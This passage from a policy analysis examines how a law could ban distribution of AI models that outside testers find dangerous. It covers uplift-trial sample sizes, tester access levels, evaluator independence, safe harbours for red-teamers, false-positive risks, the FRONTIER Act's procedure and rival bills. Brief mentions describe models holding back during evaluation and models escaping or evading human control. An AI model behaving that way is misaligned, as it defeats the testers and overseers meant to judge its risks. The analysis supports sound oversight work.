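Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The number 7.85 comes from two customary choices, a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. The significance level means that if the model had no effect, only 5% of trials would appear to show one. The power means that 80% of trials would detect a real effect of the chosen size.

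For a rise from 5% to 10%, the part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The formula gives about 430 people per group, or 860 in all, which is more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
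| 0.01% | 0.03% | about 78,000 |

With about 76 people per group, a trial can reliably detect a rise from 5% only if it reaches roughly 20%. Testing only for a rise, as Hong and colleagues did in their main test, reduces the 430 people needed per group to about 340. The bottom row shows the earlier example of a clumsy model that triples the number of successful attacks, which would require a trial too large for anyone to run.

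This is a serious problem for a ban triggered by uplift, because a model could double the number of people able to make a weapon and an honestly run trial of affordable size would probably miss it. A legislature could accept weaker statistical evidence, but the ban would then cover a larger number of harmless models. It could also let testers count intermediate steps, which more people reach. On that measure, Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That might satisfy a rule that requires only that AI more likely than not helped, but it would not show that the help was large enough to matter.

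### How much access testers need

Even a well-designed test can miss a capability if the testers see too little of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give testers: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines the first two into three levels.

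| Level | What testers get | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | They send requests and see the output, with minimal information about the model | That a capability is present, if it appears, and whether there are basic weaknesses |
| AL2, "grey box" | They also see some of the model's internal numbers, such as how likely it was to choose each word, and get substantial information | A more precise estimate of ability, with tests aimed at likely weak points |
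| AL3, "white box" | They can examine all the internal workings and fine-tune the model, with comprehensive information | The most accurate estimate of what the model could do in the wrong hands |

A developer may let testers with black-box access use a version of the model without refusals, or show them its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This reasoning helps testers tell whether a model can't do something or is holding back. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the non-profit evaluator METR this kind of access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

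The ban could work with black-box access, because a single well-documented success is enough to find a model dangerous. But testers would miss some dangerous models, and they could overestimate a model if they lacked the time or information to check a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the highest level of access may be suitable when a decision about releasing a model depends on the evaluation, as it always would under the ban.

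Testers have often had little time to evaluate a model before its release. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The ban would ease that pressure because testers could continue after the release. But with an ordinary customer account, they would face all of the model's safeguards, and limits on requests could keep them from making enough attempts for a reliable result. Open weights give testers the highest level of access to the model, but not the developer's information about training.

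Developers have good reason to be cautious about giving testers deep access, because a tester could leak trade secrets or ways to defeat safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. But a confidentiality agreement can also keep a tester from publishing the evidence for a finding.

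### Who chooses, pays and edits the testers

Testers have a reason to find no danger if they depend on the model's developer, and to exaggerate the danger if they depend on a rival. The ban would make both problems worse, because a finding of danger would remove a product from the market. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in late 2026 are a good guide to what developers will accept voluntarily, although they mostly concern how models behave and how quickly AI speeds up research, rather than weapons or hacking.

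Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. METR took no payment for its first assessment under the arrangement but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories. Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories, EconoTimes reported.

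METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to reveal that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

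A ban could not work without the complete evidence, because a court would need it before taking a product off the market, and so would any expert who wanted to challenge it. Under a reasonable compromise, the developer could keep trade secrets out of the public report but would give the authority and the court everything in confidence.

OpenAI's agreements with four organisations in November were narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms unusually clearly. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce wrote that its access was not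 comparable to an employee's.

The other three have different arrangements. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

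Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

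Testers invited by a company can still disagree with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that accounting rules would bar many METR staff from serving as independent auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The power to revoke matters more for the ban than the social ties do, because a developer could end the arrangement when a damaging finding looked likely.

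The White House's plan also lets the companies choose their testers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement behind the deadline is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that hires its auditor can usually replace it with a more agreeable one. A law could prevent this by having a public body assign the testers and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support evaluators, including with money.

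Making testers independent would not make up for a lack of methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers. Financial auditors can check accounts against accepted rules, but testers assessing this risk have to rely largely on judgement. The argument is weaker for hacking, because testers can check whether a break-in worked.

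### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

The ban gives developers a reason to keep testers away, so it also needs testers who work without the developers' permission. If a model is available only through an API, those testers need an account, which the developer can close.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described how leading AI companies already discouraged independent research. Their terms of service prohibited such work on most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and some researchers also feared lawsuits. Some chose less sensitive subjects or shared their results only with people they knew. Companies ran access programmes for selected researchers, but applicants with personal connections seemed to have an advantage.

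Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour as a remedy, meaning a promise to protect people who follow certain rules. A company would agree not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its policy on reporting flaws (the legal part) or suspend accounts for such research (the technical part). Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, so that companies do not choose their own critics. Alternatively, researchers could have a transparent way to appeal against a suspension.

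The definition of good faith comes from a 2022 US Department of Justice policy on computer security. Researchers must be testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to improve safety. Longpre and colleagues extended this to any unwanted behaviour that a company normally forbids users to provoke. The extension matters for the ban because a model that helps with a weapon may be working exactly as it was trained to, with no flaw in the usual sense.

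The 2024 proposal asked companies to make these commitments voluntarily, which would not be enough for a ban. In 2024 a finding could embarrass a company or oblige it to fix something, but under the ban it could end sales of the company's main product. A company could withdraw a voluntary promise as soon as it faced that risk, so the legislature would have to write the protection into the law. The protection should cover giving evidence to the authorities as well as testing, because a finding depends on researchers being able to report their results safely.

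Legal protection for testers would also attract people who are not researchers. A criminal caught getting a model's help with an attack could claim to have been testing it, and a developer's rival could pay for repeated tests in the hope of finding a danger. Requiring testers to register with a university or public body before they start, and to keep full records, would mostly prevent such false claims. Rivals are harder to deal with because their evidence may be sound. A sensible rule would require testers to disclose who pays them and require someone else to repeat the test.

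A safe harbour alone gives testers only the access an ordinary customer has. To get a version of the model without safeguards, they would need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

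## How a finding becomes a ban

A finding has no legal force by itself, so the law has to specify who must act on it, how quickly, and how the developer can respond. In the simplest version of the ban, distributing a model becomes illegal as soon as a tester publishes a finding that it is dangerous. That version would be fast and would leave lobbyists no official to pressure, but it would also ban any model that a tester wrongly found dangerous.

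### Why one finding should not be enough

Suppose ten testers examine a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. The chance that all ten get it right is only about 60%, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of them "shows" the model to be dangerous:

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40*

If ten testers examined each of fifty safe models a year, the law would ban about 20 of them.

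Now suppose that a finding counts only if a second tester, with the same 5% error rate, repeats the work and agrees. The chance that any one of the ten sets off a false ban falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the overall chance falls to about 2.5%:

*1 − (1 − 0.05²)¹⁰ ≈ 0.025*

That is about one false ban a year instead of 20.

Both results assume that the testers' errors are independent, meaning that one tester's mistake makes another's no more likely. But testers share question sets, software and ideas about what counts as success. If a flaw in a task misled the first tester, a second who uses the same task may well repeat the mistake. If the second tester repeats it half the time, and the ten original testers still err independently, the chance of a false ban is about 22%. If all the testers always erred together, the chance would be 5% with or without confirmation. The confirming tester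 should therefore build a new version of the task, and the first tester should not help choose the confirming tester.

Even if only one tester examined each model, many bans would be mistaken, because most models are safe. If five of 100 models are dangerous, a tester who catches 80% of those and wrongly flags about 5% of the safe ones will flag four dangerous models and about five safe ones, so more than half of the findings will be wrong. If an equally good second tester has to agree, about three correct findings will remain, and a wrong one will get through in about one of every four such batches of 100 models.

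Requiring a second tester to confirm each finding means catching fewer dangerous models. In that example, a single tester catches 80% of them, but both testers catch only 64%. The loss is smaller when many testers examine the same model, because each has another chance to find the danger. Confirmation also takes time. A laboratory can rerun a recorded hacking attack in days, but a second trial with volunteers takes months.

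The 5% error rate is only an illustration. The real rate is probably much lower for a logged break-in, which anyone can check. But 5% is a fair guess for an uplift trial that tests only for a rise in success at the usual 5% significance level.

### From notice to appeal

A developer should get notice of a confirmed finding and a chance to answer it, but a dangerous model could do harm in the meantime. The usual legal solution is a temporary stop followed by a prompt hearing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out such a procedure in detail. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the details here come from the July text.

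The procedure can begin with an independent verification organisation, a private tester that the Commerce Department licenses. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years have to hire one. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, that means roughly five companies. The verifier reports at least every six months. If it concludes that a model's protections are inadequate and that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

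The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of a few listed things, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The bill counts such a risk as "imminent" if it is "present or impending", so nobody has to show that a disaster is about to happen. Heron's break-ins at small companies would probably still not qualify unless the testers could explain how one incident might cause more than $1 billion of property damage.

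The definition also partly settles what to compare a model with. It excludes information that people could get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's chatbot also gives them. But the part about weapons uses the phrase "not publicly available" without limiting it to non-AI sources, so a developer could argue that practical help is already public if a rival's model gives it.

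The Secretary has no deadline for answering a verifier's referral and no duty to act on it. If the Secretary acts, the first order is provisional. It requires only a preliminary judgement that the danger exists, and it takes effect when the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and offer it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing.

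| Days after the provisional order | What happens under the July bill |
|---|---|
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

If the hearing ends early, the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. At the hearing, the Secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the first independent review comes from a federal court in Washington. Except on constitutional claims, that court can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, so a developer could lose 45 days of sales to a mistaken order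 that no court ever reviews.

The developer can challenge a final order in court, and the court must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Judges would ask whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is an easier standard for the government to meet than proving in court that the model is dangerous. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

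An order can be narrower than a total ban on distribution. It can apply only to certain customers, uses or ways of accessing the model, or only while particular safeguards are missing. It can also go further and stop a company from developing a model or using it internally. An order covers fine-tuned versions unless it exempts them.

The July bill has better rules for ending an order than for starting one. Each order must state what would end it and describe the fix, if there is one. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. Renewing a final order requires a new finding based on the facts at that time, so it's hard to keep an order in place once the evidence no longer supports it.

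Under the bill, risk triggers an order, so better safeguards could be enough to lift one. If ability alone triggered a ban, the developer would have to remove the ability from the model, and nobody can prove that it is gone. A workable rule would lift the ban if testers with full access to the repaired model could not reproduce the danger in a set amount of time. At least one tester should be new, because a developer might repair only what the original test measured.

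The July bill allows officials to order a second assessment to reproduce a finding but doesn't require one, and a provisional order can go ahead without any technical assessment. That is defensible for a 45-day stop, but a final order ought to require independent replication of the finding.

The bill also gives verifiers mixed incentives. It protects them from nearly all lawsuits by victims if they miss a danger and a catastrophe follows, but it doesn't clearly protect them from a developer's lawsuit over a false alarm. This would encourage verifiers to stay silent about possible dangers. However, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be badly protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

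Many dangerous models could fall outside the procedure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models below the threshold, the bill will give the Secretary no authority over those models.

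### Who should give the order

A legislature can make a finding binding automatically, leave the decision to a regulator, or require a court order.

Automatic illegality is the fastest option and the closest to the plain words of the ban. It resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2024 proposal that accredited auditors should be able to prohibit a release themselves. Developers and their rivals would then pressure the testers, and nobody would check whether the evidence met the legal definition before the developer had to shut down its product. Confirmation by a second tester reduces experimental errors, but it doesn't help if both testers misread the statute.

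A regulator can also act within days, demand more data, or dismiss an obviously bad finding. But regulators have political superiors. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and under the July FRONTIER Act the Secretary must consult the department's new head of AI security but can overrule that official. A Secretary could use a weak finding against a company because the president disliked it, or ignore a strong one to protect a company the president favoured.

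The July bill protects developers against abusive orders much better than it protects the public against a Secretary who ignores warnings. If the Secretary issues an order, the developer gets written reasons and a hearing, and Congress gets a copy within three days. Another clause forbids every federal official, including the president, from using any other procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary ignores a verifier's warning, the bill requires no written reasons, hearing or notice to Congress. Congress could easily improve the bill by giving the Secretary two weeks to publish reasons for refusing to act, and by letting a court review them.

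Courts are the least exposed to political pressure, because federal judges have life tenure and both sides can challenge the evidence. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but a full decision usually takes much longer. Judges would also have to choose between the developer's experts and the testers' experts in a field with few settled methods.

Obernolte and Trahan first left the decision to block a product to the courts. Their June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that if a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This would be slower than an order from the Secretary, but no single official could suppress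 the finding, because many attorneys general could bring the case. In July the sponsors gave the power to block products to the Secretary instead.

It would make sense to involve both an agency and a court. The agency could temporarily halt a model's distribution based on a confirmed finding, and the court would have about six weeks to decide whether the halt should continue. If the agency did nothing, a state attorney general could take the finding to the court. Constitutional limits might rule out some versions of this, particularly a halt before any hearing.

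The law also needs a default for when officials miss a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which developers can release a model if the government's evaluator, CAISI, misses its deadline. Such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under the ban, a missed testing deadline should change nothing, since untested models are legal. A missed deadline for deciding on a confirmed finding is more serious. In that case, the temporary stop should probably last until a court has reviewed the case, with a firm time limit so that delay doesn't become a permanent ban.

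### The proposals of late 2026

Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a programme for evaluating advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on whether a model must pass a test before release, and two of them would require approval first or come close to requiring it. The table also includes two proposals that no member of Congress had introduced by early December.

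| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who or what stops a model | Can a developer release an untested model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Published by the Future of Life Institute on 4 December | Independent testers | A ban on the most dangerous systems | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | No, once the main rules apply |
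| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, announced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by withholding approval | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | House bill | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department | Yes, under the July text |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Apparently yes |

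The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, by Hamza Chaudhry, responds to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human control. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed AI systems that could pose these threats, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. That ban resembles the one examined here, but because the Act would require testing before use, the burden would fall on the developer of any untested model.

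The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues call the strongest of the three, comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government staff inside the companies would test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities.

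The SAFE AI Act would create a separate emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This standard is much vaguer than the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It lets officials respond to a danger that nobody predicted, but makes it harder for testers to know what they have to show. The bill provides for civil penalties. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

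Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on 3 December, is the clearest approval regime of the group. Nobody could release an advanced model without the regulator's approval. Private verifiers would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act, but a verifier that finished late would delay the release. The July FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model between assessments.

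Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. The revised version drops that restriction. It has also lost Obernolte's formal support, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

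Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act is the most like the ban, because it uses outside testers, creates a power to stop a model, and does not generally require models to pass a test first. It differs from the ban in two large ways. The Secretary can ignore the testers, and only verifiers hired by the developer have a formal route to the Secretary. A university laboratory that found the same danger could write to the Commerce Department, but the 72-hour rule would not apply.

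### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe.

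To stop a model's distribution, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, rather than rely on an evaluator's finding alone. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

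Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to block a model. The stronger evidence for this is a clause meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. The requirement to go to court is not enough to support the claim, because the right to petition would give a federal agency a power it lacks today. But preventing states from acting while making federal action this difficult could easily leave the public with less protection than before.

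Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. Hashim also said the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including with good rules on security at AI companies and ways to handle models that escape containment.

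Relying on courts is reasonable because they are the best protection against officials who want to punish a particular developer. Hashim said "a capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic. The draft could keep that protection and still be much stronger. It could require the court to weigh the harm on both sides and to treat a confirmed finding as valid unless the developer rebutted it. It could also let state attorneys general bring a case if the Commerce Department declined.

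### Other attempts to stop dangerous models

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would have had to judge that risk itself, and the ban would have applied even if no tester had found anything. The attorney general could have sued over harm that had already happened or an imminent threat to public safety, and a court could then have ordered the developer to stop.

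New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) found that the laws New York, California and Illinois have enacted focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

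Both prohibitions left developers to guess what a court would consider an "unreasonable risk" after a release. A cautious company might therefore withhold a harmless model, while a less careful company might release a dangerous one. Because the ban would depend on a finding, both companies would know when they have to stop distributing a model, though the less careful company could continue until somebody tests its model.

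Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took another approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The Department of Energy would test advanced models, and a developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model, on penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill could give the ban's testers the access they need, but it would not automatically prohibit a model that did badly, so stopping a dangerous release would require a further rule. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

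Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill that same week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on the competing bills from Hawley and Senator Bernie Sanders. A kill switch, which shuts down a running system, could help carry out an order, but somebody would still have to decide when to use it.

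Like the ban, Sanders's bill would prohibit a kind of AI because of what it can do. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, this includes systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". A new federal agency would watch for dangerous capabilities at every stage of a model's life. But the bill would also pause advanced AI development until that agency had set its rules, which would affect much more than the models it finally prohibits. The ban would instead allow a model to be distributed unless testers showed it was dangerous.

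A different group of senators was negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act works somewhat like the ban. Developers can sell general-purpose models without prior approval, but they have to meet various duties. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a panel of scientists can alert it to a suspected danger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules and, where necessary, require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall aims to get back or disable what customers already have.

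The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and can make any promises from those talks binding. A developer that defies the Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Courts can review the Commission's decisions. The main difference from the ban is that the Commission does not have to act on a tester's report, even a confirmed one.

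### The voluntary review in the United States

For now, federal testing of new models mostly depends on developers agreeing to it. President Donald Trump signed an order in early June 2026 that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). TensorFeed's *Great American AI Act preemption* describes reviews of up to 30 days before a release, with a focus on cybersecurity and national security. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. According to TensorFeed, the administration withdrew that draft on 28 May, hours before the signing, after calls from the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. If that account is right, it illustrates how easily companies can reach the officials who would decide on a ban.

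If a voluntary review finds a danger, the developer can still release the model, though refusing the government's advice may be difficult in practice. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. An informal system like this protects companies less than a statute would, because it has no written threshold, no hearing and no order for a court to review.

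The review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and a Tech Policy Press article this summer called on the government to include them. The omission is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. It also lets a developer that expects trouble with a hosted model avoid the review by publishing the weights instead.

CAISI can test published weights without the developer's invitation, as it did with GLM-5.2, but its report could not legally block further downloads. A government would need a new law to ban distribution based on such findings, and for hosted models it would also need a right of access for testers.

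## What counts as distribution

The ban would have to define distribution, because developers can let people use a model in many ways without publishing its weights. If the definition is too narrow, a developer whose model is found dangerous can switch to a form of access that the law doesn't cover. If it is too broad, the law could stop the outside testing that the ban depends on.

### From internal use to published weights

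The main forms of access range from use inside the company to weights that anyone can download.

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | Staff and the company's own AI agents use the model for any purpose | Yes, completely |
| Access for testers | Probe the model, sometimes without its refusals, and in some cases fine-tune it or examine its workings | Yes, unless the tester holds a copy |
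| Access for vetted customers | Use the model for approved work, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Yes, one customer at a time |
| Public app | Type requests and read the answers | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Public API | Send automated requests in bulk and build products on the model | Yes, though those products stop working |
| API that allows fine-tuning | Also change how the model behaves, while the altered version stays on the provider's servers | Yes, including the altered versions |
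| Weights licensed to one customer | Run, copy and alter the model in private | Only by relying on the contract |
| Weights published to all | Run, copy and alter the model, and pass it on to anyone | No |

Developers lose most of their control over a model when its weights leave their computers, even if only one customer receives them. A licence can require that customer to delete its copy if testers find the model dangerous, but the developer can't easily check that it has done so, and a single leak would make the weights public. A ban that covered only public releases would therefore miss the risk from sharing weights privately.

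Phones and laptops that run a model locally are an in-between case. The customer has the weights, perhaps in a locked file, and the developer may be able to disable the model with a software update. That won't work on a device that stays offline or whose owner has broken the lock.

Even when a developer can withdraw a model, users keep what it has already produced. For example, a customer who gets a working exploit through an API can still use it after the developer closes their account.

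A developer can also change how people can access a model after its release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lists publishing a model's weights and adding a way to fine-tune it as examples of a "substantial modification". A developer that made such a change would have to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### How laws and bills define it

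The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". "Use" covers apps and APIs, and "copying" covers downloads, so the definition includes every form of access, from serving only vetted customers to publishing the weights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety plans and incident reports, has nearly the same wording.

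The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Without such an exception, a developer would break the law by giving testers a dangerous model. But a company could abuse the exception by calling its first 10,000 customers evaluators. The words "primary purpose" should prevent that if the customers mostly use the model for their own work.

A developer's own use of a model is not deployment under this definition, because it involves no third party. The FRONTIER Act and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly support that reading, since their definitions of catastrophic risk list a developer's "use" of a model separately from its "deployment".

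New York's RAISE Act originally went further, restricting a company's own use of a model as well as its sales. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. It defined deploying a model as either using it or making it "foreseeably available" to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and compliance with the law. Amendments removed this prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's law.

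The European Union's AI Act uses terms from product safety law. A company "places a model on the market" when it first makes the model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The act's introductory text mentions APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market.

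A developer can place a model on the market only once, so a law that forbade only that act would not apply to a model already on sale. Because the ban usually takes effect after release, it would need the broader term "making available", which covers continued supply and supply by other companies. The AI Act handles models already on the market separately, by letting the Commission order their withdrawal or recall.

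The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, defines a "deployer" as someone who operates an AI system or offers it to others through a hosted interface, an application or an API. Somebody who only posts weights is not a deployer, so a ban that applied only to deployers would leave open-weight releases legal. The draft covers those releases with a second term, "distribution mode", which means the way someone provides a model. It lists four examples: open weights, open source (weights together with code and training data), hosted use, and models that run on the customer's device.

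Ball's draft doesn't ban any of these. It directs courts hearing lawsuits over harm from AI to consider the distribution mode and whether anyone had "material control". A person has material control only if they have both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. Neither factor creates a presumption for or against liability. Both would still help in drafting a ban, because they identify who can carry out an order. An API provider can cut off every user of its service, whereas a developer that has already published weights can only stop offering new copies.

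### Weights under US export rules

US export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that is "published", meaning the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it.

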